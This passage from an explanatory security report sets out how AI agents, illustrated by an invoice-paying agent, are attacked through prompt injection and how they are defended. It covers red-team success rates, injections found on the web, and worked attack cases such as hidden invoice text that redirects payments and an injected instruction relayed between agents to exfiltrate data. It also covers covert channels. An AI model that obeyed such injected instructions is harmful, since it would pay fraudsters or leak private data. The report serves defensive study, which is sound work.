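| Graphical interface | 200 | 7.14%, 7 of 14 | 0.54%, 1 of 14 | 0.25%, 1 of 14 |
| Web browser | 10 | 31.5%, 81 of 129 | 3.70%, 11 of 129 | 0%, 0 of 129 |

The safeguards are probes that check the results of tool calls for injected instructions. In the browser test, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, so an attack had to get past both the probes and the classifier. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its hopeful title on the zero in the last row.

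That conclusion goes too far. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real situations, finding no successful attacks would be compatible with attacks succeeding in up to about 2.3 per cent of scenarios, at 95 per cent confidence. Each scenario also allowed only ten attempts. In programming, the attacker had 200 attempts per scenario. Without safeguards, it succeeded at least once in a third of those scenarios, although fewer than six attempts in a thousand worked. The attacker, an automated tool from Gray Swan, had also refined its methods on earlier models, so it had not fully adapted to Opus 5.

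A good result may also reflect the weakness of the attacks more than the strength of the model. VentureBeat reported that all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed in a programming environment in February 2026. By July, Anthropic was reporting a 7 per cent attack success rate in programming for Opus 4.8, a later model. The most likely explanation is that the tests had become harder.

These figures come from a developer's tests of its own products, and comparable figures from others are scarce. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on the model's connections to other services. The best comparison across companies is Gray Swan's 2026 benchmark, built with AISI, its US counterpart and several developers. It uses 1,130 attacks that human participants devised and that worked on several models. An attacker given 15 attempts succeeded at least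 once 2.0 per cent of the time against Opus 5, 16.5 per cent against Meta's Muse Spark, and between 20.0 and 43.9 per cent against the three GPT-5.6 models. Anthropic ran its own models without extra safeguards, whereas the others may have had some. The benchmark's attacks are fixed, but the results suggest that the choice of model can change the risk by a factor of ten or more.

Newer or stronger models are not necessarily more resistant to prompt injection. In the browser test without safeguards, attackers succeeded in 9 of 129 scenarios against Anthropic's Sonnet 5 and in 71 against its Mythos 5.

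This progress lowers the probability in the second premise without removing it. If each attempt has a 0.2 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of a hundred independent attempts succeeds is about 18 per cent, compared with 63 per cent if each has a 1 per cent chance. A company might reasonably accept that risk for an agent that summarises newsletters, but probably should not for one that can pay invoices. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, concluded that prevention is impossible in general but is getting much better in specific cases. According to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, wrote that it is not the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on".

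### Attacks on the open web

Laboratory results don't show how often people attempt prompt injection. In April 2026 Google published a search of Common Crawl, an archive that adds 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. The researchers first looked for phrases typical of prompt injection, such as those addressing an AI directly. Many matches came from articles about prompt injection, so the researchers then used Google's Gemini model to check whether each passage fitted the rest of its page. People reviewed the remaining matches.

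Most of the injections Google found were fairly harmless. Some site owners had hidden jokes that changed an assistant's tone, or had asked assistants to include useful context when summarizing their pages. Businesses tried to get assistants to recommend them over competitors. Other sites tried to keep AI systems away, and one sent them to a page that never finished loading. A small number of injections were meant to steal data, and several were meant to delete the files on a user's machine, but Google thought the deletion example it published was unlikely to work. It found no significant use of the advanced methods researchers had already described publicly.

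The malicious category grew by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Google reported the increase without the counts, so it could represent many new attacks or few. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that the security firm Forcepoint published similar evidence from the web in the same week.

Google's method probably makes attackers look less skilled than they are, because it searches for well-known phrases, and the attacks that beat the filters in Nasr and colleagues' study often contained none. The archive also leaves out most social media and all private email, where an attack on the invoice agent would arrive. Although the study is good evidence that people are experimenting with injections, it is weak evidence that careful attacks are rare. Google expects attacks to grow in scale and sophistication as agents become more valuable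 targets and AI makes attacks easier to prepare.

### Separate channels and human clerks

Someone could instead reject the first premise, since a model doesn't have to read everything as one stream. A commenter on Schneier's post made this point, arguing that the research behind his claim of impossibility concerned users' own harmful requests and that other architectures seem possible. The objection is fair, because David C's argument is about current LLMs, and even he writes only that injection may never be totally mitigated. A future model might receive each token with a label of its origin that no text could imitate.

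Such a model would make it much harder for an invoice to pass as the company's standing instructions. The invoice would still have to influence the model's actions, because it supplies the amount and the due date. A fraudster could then leave out the instructions and print a false account number on a convincing invoice. Separate channels would be an improvement because they would reduce some prompt injections to ordinary fraud, but the company would still need to check account numbers against a record that vendors cannot edit.

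People fall for fraud too. A clerk may well believe a fake letter about a vendor's new bank account, and nobody concludes that companies should stop employing clerks. On this view, demanding a perfect boundary holds the agent to an unfair standard.

A clerk who has seen three strange invoices this week will probably look harder at the fourth, while the agent starts each one afresh unless its software keeps notes. Clerks also differ from one another, whereas a text that works on one copy of a model has a good chance of working on the others. The comparison is still useful because careful companies don't rely on a clerk's judgement alone. They expect that someone will eventually be fooled, so they limit the possible loss by requiring a second signature for large payments and calling the vendor on a known number before changing an account.

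David C recommends the same for LLMs. He assumes that a successful injection could do as much harm as an attacker with direct access to the system's tools, and advises against using an LLM where that risk is intolerable. For the invoice agent as the company first built it, this means assuming that anyone who can send an email can also use its bank login.

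## Permissions and identity

The harm a hijacked agent can do with the company's bank login depends on what that login allows. Least privilege is the rule that a component gets only the access its current task needs. An agent that compares invoices with contracts, for example, needs to read contracts but not to edit them.

To apply the rule, the company's systems must determine who is making each request (authentication), what that person or program may do (authorisation), and on whose behalf it is acting (delegation). For example, a courier collecting a parcel for someone shows an identity card (authentication) and a signed letter from the addressee (delegation), and the clerk checks that the courier may take this particular parcel (authorisation).

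### Borrowed logins

The quickest way to get an agent working is often to give it an employee's password. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, calls this a common pattern. Suppose the invoice agent logs in as Maria, who runs accounts payable. The bank can't tell whether Maria or the agent ordered a payment, so authentication has failed. The agent can do everything Maria can, including things it doesn't need to do to process invoices, so authorisation is too broad. The records show only Maria acting for herself, so nobody can tell what she delegated, and she could deny a payment she made or be blamed for one the agent made.

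A shared service account, which belongs to programs instead of a person, has similar problems. If the warehouse agent uses the same account, the bank can't tell the two agents apart. Both have every permission that either one needs, and no person's name appears in the log.

Programs often log in with an API key, a long string of characters that they send with each request. NIST points out that the key does not prove identity, because anyone who obtains it can use it. Keys often grant broad access and stay valid for a long time, and people leave them in configuration files and logs.

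### One payment, step by step

An agent could pay the paper supplier's invoice for 18,400 euros using its own identity, a central check and a task token. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend the separate identity and the central check. The task token comes from OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents.

1. The agent's software proves its identity by signing a fresh random number with a private key that only this agent holds. An identity service checks the signature and looks the agent up in a register of approved agents.
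2. The service issues a task token, a signed record that names the agent, the person it acts for (Maria) and the purpose, which is to process this invoice.
3. The software exchanges the token for a credential that can order one payment and expires after five minutes. It keeps the credential out of the context window, so the model cannot reveal it.
4. The payment tool sends the request to a policy decision point, a separate program that applies the company's rules. This program checks that the agent is still on the register, that the vendor is still approved, and that the task and Maria's own authority cover the payment. Nothing the model writes can change the rules.
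5. The payment tool sends the order to the bank. A log that the agent cannot edit records the agent, Maria, the task, the payee, the amount and the result.

The supplier's email started this task, not Maria. The software must not treat the supplier as the person the agent acts for, because that would let a stranger delegate the company's authority. Maria therefore has to delegate a class of tasks in advance, such as paying invoices that match a purchase order, and take responsibility for payments she has never seen.

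A payment can be wrong even with a perfect record of identity. In OpenAI's example, an invoice agent notices that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and amount may be permitted, but a renewal is a new contract, which nobody asked the agent to sign. The policy decision point can catch this only if the company has defined the task in terms that software can check, for instance by requiring an existing purchase order.

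The system checks permission at every request because permissions can change after start-up, as when a clerk blocked the vendor at noon. Credentials can also remain valid for too long. OpenAI warns that stopping a task may not cancel a token that another service already holds. A thief who steals a five-minute credential can use it for at most five minutes, compared with up to a year for a key that the company changes annually. Because every request needs a check, payments have to stop whenever the policy decision point is down.

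### Standards for agent identity

Much of this sequence can run on existing standards. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists the candidate standards for a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). SPIFFE gives running programs cryptographic identities, which would cover the first step. OAuth defines the tokens that carry permissions, and Next Generation Access Control is a way of writing the rules for the policy decision point. SCIM creates and removes identities across many systems at once.

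The February 2026 paper is a proposal made up largely of questions, such as how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action. It covers agents inside an organisation and leaves those from untrusted outside sources for later. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a talk scheduled for November. The centre has since published a summary of the responses and opened an online resource hub, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, but that page still lists the draft project description as a future step. Respondents to a separate NIST consultation broadly agreed that the basic principles of cybersecurity still apply to agents but need adapting, according to *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin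 and colleagues, 2026).

Some work to adapt identity and permission standards to AI agents is under way. NIST mentions Rich Authorization Requests, which let a program ask for narrower permissions than traditional tokens can express, such as permission to make a single payment rather than any payment. Transaction Tokens, which are still in development, are meant to pass authority along a chain of people and agents, narrowing it at each handover. In August 2026 OpenAI noted that a proposed internet standard for agent authentication was still a draft by individual authors.

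The gaps matter little to a company that runs one agent on its own servers, since it controls both the register and the rules. They will matter more when a vendor's agent starts negotiating with the company's agent, because neither firm controls the other's register. Online shops are worse off still, because they may be unable to tell an agent from a person if customers give their passwords to agents.

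### The procurement agent before and after

Suppose the company's bank account holds 2 million euros. The table compares the agent's original permissions with a set based on what an ordinary invoice requires.

| System | Before | Largest loss before | After | Largest loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Pay any amount to any account | 2,000,000 euros | Pay approved vendors up to 25,000 euros per payment and 60,000 per day | 60,000 euros per day |
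| Vendor records | Read and edit all | Every future payment goes to a fraudster | Read the record of the invoice's vendor | One vendor's details leak |
| Contract archive | Read, edit and delete all | All terms leak or all contracts disappear | Read the contract with the invoice's vendor | One vendor's terms leak |
| Mailbox | Read, send and delete anything | All correspondence leaks, and fraudsters write in the company's name | Read the invoice inbox and send a standard confirmation to the vendor's address on file | Invoices leak, or a vendor receives a false confirmation |
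| Memory | Read and write | False notes affect later invoices | None | None |

The total loss at the bank depends on how quickly somebody notices the fraud. If a clerk checks the account every working morning, a fraud that starts after Friday's check can use the allowances for Friday, Saturday, Sunday and early Monday, a total of 240,000 euros. Blocking weekend payments would halve that and cost the company almost nothing.

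The bank itself has to enforce the limits. If only the payment tool enforces them, anyone who steals the bank login can bypass it. OpenAI similarly advises placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits.

The new permissions stop an outsider from sending money to an unknown account, but an employee who can edit vendor records could still redirect payments. The permissions also would not stop the double payment, because two payments of 18,400 euros total 36,800 euros, well within the daily limit. Least privilege limits how much money such a mistake can lose, but it does not detect the mistake.

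### Access that grows

Permissions tend to accumulate. For example, an administrator might let an agent read the whole contract archive to settle one dispute, and then nobody removes the access afterwards. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners call this scope creep. They recommend revoking extra rights as soon as the sub-task ends and forbidding agents to change their own privileges. Putting an expiry date on every grant also helps, because nobody has to remember to remove the access and anyone who wants to keep it has to make a case for it.

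An agent's access can also grow without anyone granting it. An update may allow a connector that could only read records to change them, so OpenAI advises blocking new functions until their owner has reviewed them. NIST warns that agents may find orphaned credentials, which belong to no current user, and use them to gain more privileges. Limiting an agent's access therefore includes removing old keys from the files it can read.

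Least privilege is harder to set when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do, a problem Booth and colleagues raise but don't solve. An ordinary invoice takes the same six steps every time, so the company can list the permissions. But a disputed delivery might lead the agent from an email to a delivery note and then to the warehouse records, with each document determining which one it needs next.

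Granting the agent access to everything at the start would defeat the purpose of limiting access. Asking Maria about each document would soon cause what NIST calls consent fatigue, in which people click "allow" just to keep the work moving. Developers are also working on "flight plans", sets of actions that a person approves in advance, but a plan cannot list documents that nobody yet knows are relevant. OpenAI advises starting with narrow access and pausing for a new decision when a legitimate task needs more. The person deciding should see the proposed effect, the system involved and the destination of any data, rather than rely on the agent's explanation, which hidden text in a document could have influenced.

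For the disputed delivery, the best compromise is probably to let the agent read widely but not pay, edit or send email. It would report its findings to Maria, who would act on them herself. A malicious document could still bias the report, but the agent could not act on the document's instructions.

### Three rules of thumb

Permissions that are reasonable separately can be dangerous together. Three rules of thumb try to identify the dangerous combinations.

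The simplest rule comes from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, and David C recommends it as an "attractively simple approach". When a model reads text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's level. If the text has several authors, the agent should presumably keep only the privileges they all share. The rule depends on knowing who wrote what, which is hard to determine for a forwarded email.

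*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against letting one agent combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can plant instructions in the content that make such an agent send the data out. GitHub's official connector for agents, for example, combined all three. An agent could read public issues that anyone can file, open private code repositories, and publish what it found in a proposed change. Vendors usually fixed such flaws by blocking the channel used to send the data, but Willison points out that there are almost limitless channels, including requesting an image from an attacker's website.

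Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea beyond data theft. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change the state of a system or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three must at least be supervised, through human approval or another reliable check. The procurement agent has all three, because it reads strangers' invoices, sees contracts and orders payments.

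Each rule forbids something useful and permits something harmful.

| Rule | Useful task it forbids | Harm it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Privileges drop to the author's | Paying an invoice that a vendor emailed, since vendors may not order payments | The agent pays twice after reading only the finance director's instructions |
| Lethal trifecta | Answering a vendor's email with a price from its contract | Hidden text in an invoice makes an agent with no way to communicate externally delete the contract archive |
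| Rule of Two | Paying emailed invoices overnight without supervision | A fraudster's email makes an agent with no private data publish a false account number on the company's website |

Dropping privileges is the strictest of the three approaches for an agent that handles email. Its author conceded that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents", according to The Record. Meta also admits that its rule works poorly for background work in which human approval is disruptive or ineffective.

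In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison welcomed Meta's Rule of Two because it covers changes of state, which his trifecta leaves out. He later added that combining untrustworthy input with the power to change things can do harm even without private data, as in the website example. Meta could count the website as a sensitive system, but then almost anything worth changing would be sensitive too, and the combination would be safe only in places like test environments. Meta says that the rule supplements least privilege and does not protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges.

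An agent can also switch between combinations. In Meta's example, an agent searches the internet first and then loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Another option is to start a new session with an empty context window. A new session would not be enough for the original procurement agent, because its memory could carry over a note based on a fraudster's invoice. The company has to treat such a note as untrustworthy too.

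## Keeping untrusted data away from decisions

The three rules of thumb treat everything an agent has read in a session the same way. Once a vendor's email is in the context window, the whole agent counts as exposed to it. But a payment combines data from different sources, such as an account number from the company's own records and an amount from the invoice. Information-flow control labels each piece of data separately to record who may see it and how far the company trusts it, and rules govern what the labelled data may influence. Ordinary software enforces these rules, so they apply whatever the model produces.

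### Labels and two rules

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, a study from Microsoft, describe two kinds of label. A confidentiality label can list the people who may read a piece of data, and an integrity label can list the people who could have written it. When a program combines two pieces, *x* and *y*, it combines their labels too:

- readers(*xy*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)
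- writers(*xy*) = writers(*x*) ∪ writers(*y*)

Suppose only Maria and the finance director may read a contract price, and only Maria and the warehouse manager may read a delivery note. Only Maria may then read a report that draws on both. Anyone who could have written either document could have influenced the report. Many systems simply label data as secret or public and as trusted or untrusted, rather than listing every possible reader and writer.

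Two basic rules use these labels:

- **Secret data must not reach public outputs.** The system may send *x* over a channel only if everyone who can read the channel may read *x*, or readers(channel) ⊆ readers(*x*).
- **Untrusted data must not steer privileged actions.** A tool call *f*(*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ) with real consequences may run only if the choice of *f* and every argument *a*ᵢ are trusted.

The secrecy rule limits what a prompt injection can leak, but it does not prevent the injection. The integrity rule stops an outsider from triggering a payment, even one that reveals no secrets.

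The rules are hard to apply to a model's output, which may depend on any text in the context window. The cautious choice is to give the output the labels of all the text in the window. A single untrusted email then makes every later payment request untrusted. When Costa and colleagues enforced such rules on an ordinary agent, it completed 37.5 per cent of a set of banking tasks, down from 98.8 per cent. A more useful system has to keep untrusted text out of the context window the model uses for planning.

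### A planner that never reads the mail

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed dividing the work between two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program, called the controller, passes data between them and stores it in variables.

If Maria asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model requests the email, and the controller stores it as $VAR1. The privileged model then requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model, stores the summary as $VAR2 and shows it to Maria. The privileged model receives only the variable names. Willison allowed one exception, for when the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed list of categories. The controller can then verify that the answer is on the list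 and pass it to the privileged model.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad", partly because it is complicated to build, and one mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection. Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind described another weakness. In their example, a user asks the system to send Bob a document he requested, and the quarantined model extracts Bob's address from the meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can make that model return a different address, and the system then sends the document there, even though its plan is unchanged.

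### CaMeL and the hostile invoice

The DeepMind researchers' answer was CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning". Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted version of the language Python. It sees no emails, files or web pages.
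2. Where the program needs information from untrusted text, it calls the quarantined model, which must return a value of a specified type, such as an email address.
3. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, records which values each new value was derived from.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy, which can allow the call or deny it. The system can also ask the user to approve a call.

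*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the labels more precisely. Each value carries its Sources (where it came from) and its Readers (who may see it). A policy is a short Python function that receives the tool's name, the arguments and their labels.

Suppose Maria's standing request is to pay the newest invoice if it matches an open purchase order. A fraudster sends a PDF in the paper supplier's name for 18,400 euros. Hidden text in it claims that the supplier has a new bank account and asks the agent to email back every other paper contract. A simplified program would handle it like this:

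1. `mail = newest_invoice_email()`
   The interpreter fetches the email and labels it as coming from outside.
2. `text = convert_pdf(mail)`
   The text inherits the label. The interpreter adds the converter as a source, because its supplier could have altered the text.
3. `inv = ask_quarantined("vendor number, amount, account", text)`
   The quarantined model reads the hidden instructions and may well follow them, but it can only return three values. It returns the real supplier's number, 18,400 and the fraudster's account. The interpreter marks all three as untrusted.
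4. `vendor = vendor_record(inv.vendor_number)`
   The policy allows lookups. The record comes from the company's database, although an untrusted number selected it.
5. `order = open_order(vendor)`
   The program finds a purchase order for 18,400 euros.
6. `if inv.amount == order.amount:`
   The invoice affects whether the program continues or stops, but it cannot add another option.
7. `pay(vendor.account, order.amount)`
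   The policy allows payments only to an account from the vendor records and for an amount from a purchase order. The money goes to the real supplier.
8. `confirm(vendor.email, order.number)`
   The confirmation goes to the address on file. No line of the program searches for other contracts, so the request for them has no effect.

The fraudster gets nothing, though the company may have paid its supplier before the paper arrived.

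If the privileged model had written `pay(inv.account, inv.amount)` in line 7 by mistake, the dual-model pattern alone would not have stopped the money from going to the fraudster. CaMeL's interpreter would have traced the account number to the email, and the policy would have blocked the payment.

A strict integrity rule would also have blocked the correct version of line 7, because that line uses an untrusted vendor number to select the record. To allow that line, the company has to decide that it is acceptable for a fraudster to be able to choose among approved vendors with open orders, but not add a vendor.

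### How FIDES differs

FIDES, Costa and colleagues' system, keeps the usual loop in which the model chooses each step after seeing the last result. If a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the context window's, the software stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can still read trusted results and change its plan in response, whereas a CaMeL program can react only through branches that the privileged model wrote in advance.

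In FIDES, the model can also open a variable, but the context window then takes on the contents' label, and the policy may block later actions. A safer option is to ask a quarantined model a question with a restricted set of answers, such as whether an email is an invoice, a reminder or a dispute. FIDES can record the answer's type in its label. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, which is too little to contain an instruction, so a policy may let a privileged action depend on it.

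| | CaMeL | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Sources of each value | Trusted or untrusted, or a set of possible writers |
| Secrecy | Permitted readers | Secret or public, or a set of permitted readers |
| Amount of information | Not in the label | Type of the value, such as yes-or-no, a fixed list or free text |
| What carries labels | Values in the program | Messages, tool calls, arguments and variables |
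| Who chooses the next step | The program | The model, from what it is allowed to see |

CaMeL's labels record more about where a value came from, so a policy can distinguish an account number in the vendor records from one in a contract. FIDES can do this only if its operator uses more than two levels of trust. But FIDES also labels the model's context, which CaMeL does not need to do because its planner never receives the results.

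### What each design gives up

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current language models, so all six of their patterns restrict what the agent can do.

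| Pattern | How it works | What the agent gives up | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Using a result to choose the next step | Nothing through the results |
| Plan then execute | The model lists its tool calls before reading untrusted data | Changing the plan after reading | Change the contents of a call, such as the text of an email |
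| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Reading several documents together | Get its own document misclassified |
| Dual LLM | One model plans, and another without tools reads | Planning from the text itself | Falsify a value in a variable |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that software then runs on the data | Taking steps the program does not contain | Falsify a value the program uses |
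| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's words after the model has turned them into a query | Fitting the answer to the user's exact wording | Influence the query |

Their example of map-reduce is an agent that finds this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A naive version reads all the files in one context window, so one malicious file could make the agent send other files to an attacker. With map-reduce, a separate model reads each file and outputs only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can still cause the model to classify it as an invoice, but an attacker could achieve the same by submitting a real one.

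The company could use different patterns for different jobs. Map-reduce suits sorting incoming mail, while a program suits paying an ordinary invoice because the steps hardly vary. The disputed delivery, in which each document determines which one to read next, fits none of the patterns well.

### Tasks completed and attacks stopped

Most of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. Researchers run each task once without an attack to see whether the agent completes it. They then plant instructions in the emails, files or web pages the agent reads and check whether it achieves the attacker's goal.

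Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with the newer GPT-5.2 and compared it with their own agent, Randori.

| System | Test | Tasks completed without attacks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | All four settings, GPT-4o | 84% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | All four settings, GPT-4o | 42% | 0 |
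| FIDES with policy checks | All four settings, GPT-4o | 50% | 0 |
| CaMeL without policies | Banking, GPT-5.2 | 67% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL with policies | Banking, GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| Randori | Banking, GPT-5.2 | 75% | 2 of 432 |

The percentages for GPT-4o are simple averages of the four settings, and the attack counts leave out cases that Costa and colleagues judged harmless or wrongly scored. FIDES reduced the number of tasks lost to policy checks, but its users would still have completed about two-fifths fewer tasks than with an unprotected agent. With o1, a model trained to reason at length, FIDES's advantage over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

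The banking test was small, with 16 tasks run three times each, and some of the attacked CaMeL runs did not finish. Still, separating the models stopped nearly all the attacks before any policy applied. Garby and colleagues explain that in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed an action that the agent's program would never contain. CaMeL's policies stopped the few remaining attacks but also nearly halved the number of tasks completed.

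Randori checks its rules on every run and avoids most of this loss through endorsement. Before it reads any outside data, the model can mark in its program which untrusted data the user has asked it to act on. If Maria asks it to pay the bill in a particular file, the program may use that file's account number. In both successful attacks, the user had told the agent to pay as a file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Without endorsement, Randori would block the attack, but it could not do the task either. An invoice agent without purchase orders or vendor records would be in the same position.

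*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) offers some independent support for FIDES's rules, reporting that they cut attack success on AgentDojo to below 1 per cent when different software enforced them.

The protection also takes more computing time. Model providers charge for tokens, and *Kairos* (2026) reports that CaMeL uses about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as a single agent. The Kairos system checks an agent's actions against a policy without using a model, and uses a model only for cases the policy doesn't settle. It used 17.7 per cent more tokens on ordinary runs and 33.6 per cent more under attack. CaMeL's extra cost would be trivial for an invoice of 18,400 euros but might matter for an agent that sorts thousands of emails a day.

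### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL's protection can fail when several agents work together, even if each runs CaMeL. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. A second agent read the applicant database, where the researchers had hidden an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent put the summary into its message to a third agent, which sent notifications. The third agent's privileged model treated the message as its user's request and added a line to its program that emailed the data to the attacker.

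The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message into two parts. The receiving agent's privileged model reads the instruction, while data from tools is passed as variables hidden from that model. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains tool data. The procurement agent would need this protection if its invoice reports served as instructions to the warehouse or budgeting agent.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacks per model and setup. On average, 12.9 per cent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL in each agent and none with multi-CaMeL. They set no security policies, so these results measure only the effect of separating plans from data. Without CaMeL, success rates differed widely between models, with attacks succeeding 36.1 per cent of the time against GPT-4.1 but never against GPT-5.5.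 The researchers warn that attacks adapted to GPT-5.5 might work.

The restrictions also seem to reduce newer models' performance less. On a separate set of 112 professional tasks, CaMeL lowered completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. For those two, Multi-CaMeL lowered completion by less than one point more than CaMeL did.

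### Successors and products

CaMeLoT adds a check before CaMeL runs a program. It converts the program into a diagram of all the paths it could take and tests them against rules about the order of steps, such as a rule that a purchase-order check must come before every payment. If a path breaks a rule, the software describes it to the privileged model, which can repair the program. This avoids starting a run that would fail at the last step. Nikolaou and colleagues simplify loops in the diagram, so the check may reject some safe programs.

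*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) instead restricts the programming language in which the agent writes its actions, so the agent needs no separate planner. Its system, TACIT, completed about as many AgentDojo tasks as CaMeL and stopped all but one attack. In that attack, the agent booked the right hotel but quoted reviews that recommended another. Its policy allowed it to quote them.

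In August 2026, SC Media ran an article by an author at the security company Sophos, who wrote that no mainstream agent software, including Claude Code, Cursor and Gemini CLI, had adopted CaMeL or the dual-model pattern. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta*, online by 12 May, makes the same claim. On 20 May, Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced the release of FIDES in Agent Framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building agents. The documentation describes the feature as experimental. The Sophos claim may still hold for the products it named, but developers can now use at least one of these designs without building it themselves, though they still have to label their data and choose policies.

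### What the guarantee leaves out

Untrusted text cannot make these systems take an action that the policy forbids, provided the user's request is honest, the labels are correct and the software works as intended. In CaMeL, untrusted text also cannot add a step to the program. This holds however cleverly an attacker words the text, so repeated attempts do not raise the chance of success as they do against a filter.

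The policy itself may be wrong. If the company labels the contract archive as trusted but lets vendors upload files to it, a fraudster can upload false account numbers that the system will treat as trusted. A correct policy can also become wrong when someone adds a tool. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, admitted that he found such policies hard to think through.

Permitted fields can contain false information. An injection in a calendar entry can't change who receives the day's schedule, but it can change the schedule's contents. A vendor can claim in an invoice that the paper arrived yesterday, and the quarantined model will copy the claim into its summary for Maria. Labels show that the claim came from the vendor but not whether it is true, so the company has to compare it with the warehouse records.

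Some tasks need a plan that depends on what the agent reads. Costa and colleagues put 43.8 per cent of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 5 per cent of its office tasks in this group. Restricted answers help if the company can list the possible next steps in advance. Otherwise, it must give up the task, do it by hand or let untrusted text influence the plan.

The user's request may also contain an attacker's words. Maria might paste a vendor's email into her request, and the privileged model would treat it as her instruction. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists trust in the initial request as one of three gaps in the design, along with manipulated output and side channels (indirect signs, such as timing, that reveal information).

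Garby and colleagues also found leaks in CaMeL's tracking. The interpreter marks a variable as secret when secret data leads the program to change it, but not when secret data leads the program to leave it unchanged. An email that depends on the unchanged variable can then reveal the secret. An attacker would probably struggle to exploit this, because the model that writes the program has not read the attacker's text. Costa and colleagues do not claim that FIDES stops such indirect leaks. They prove only that it blocks direct flows of secret data, since a stricter rule would forbid too many useful actions.

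Finally, users can approve what the policy would have stopped. If Maria develops consent fatigue and approves every unfamiliar account number, the money goes to the fraudster even though the labels correctly show that the number came from an email.

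## Sandboxes and other isolation

CaMeL and FIDES check only the actions that pass through their own software. If an attacker takes over the company's PDF converter, the converter can open files and network connections without any policy check. So can a program that an agent writes and runs itself. A sandbox is a place to run such code with enforced limits on the files, network, resources and secrets it can use.

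### The confinement problem

Butler Lampson described the underlying problem in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). A customer wants to run someone else's program on private data without the program leaking the data to the program's owner. The program might write the data to a file that the owner can read. It might hide the data in a legitimate output, such as the bill for its services. Or it might use a covert channel, a part of the system that nobody designed for communication. For example, it could switch the machine between busy and idle, and another program could read the pattern as a message.

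The invoice agent could leak contract prices by emailing them, putting them in the payment reference that a vendor sees on its bank statement, or encoding them in the timing of payments. The company can prevent the second by having ordinary software fill in the reference from the invoice number. Leaking prices through payment timing would be so slow that few fraudsters would bother.

Lampson's strictest remedy was total isolation, which bars the confined program from calling any other program. Few useful programs can work that way, so he also considered allowing calls to programs that are trustworthy or also confined. This rule is easy to break by accident, because a program without internet access may still be able to call a service that has it.

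### What each boundary shares with its host

Most sandboxes share something with the host, the machine that runs them, and a flaw in the shared part can let code escape. The most important shared part is usually the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls access to files, memory and devices. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and the host runs a hypervisor, a program that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones.

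| Boundary | What it shares with the host | What must fail |
|---|---|---|
| Process restrictions, which forbid a program certain files and operations | The whole operating system | The kernel, or the list of rules if it has a gap |
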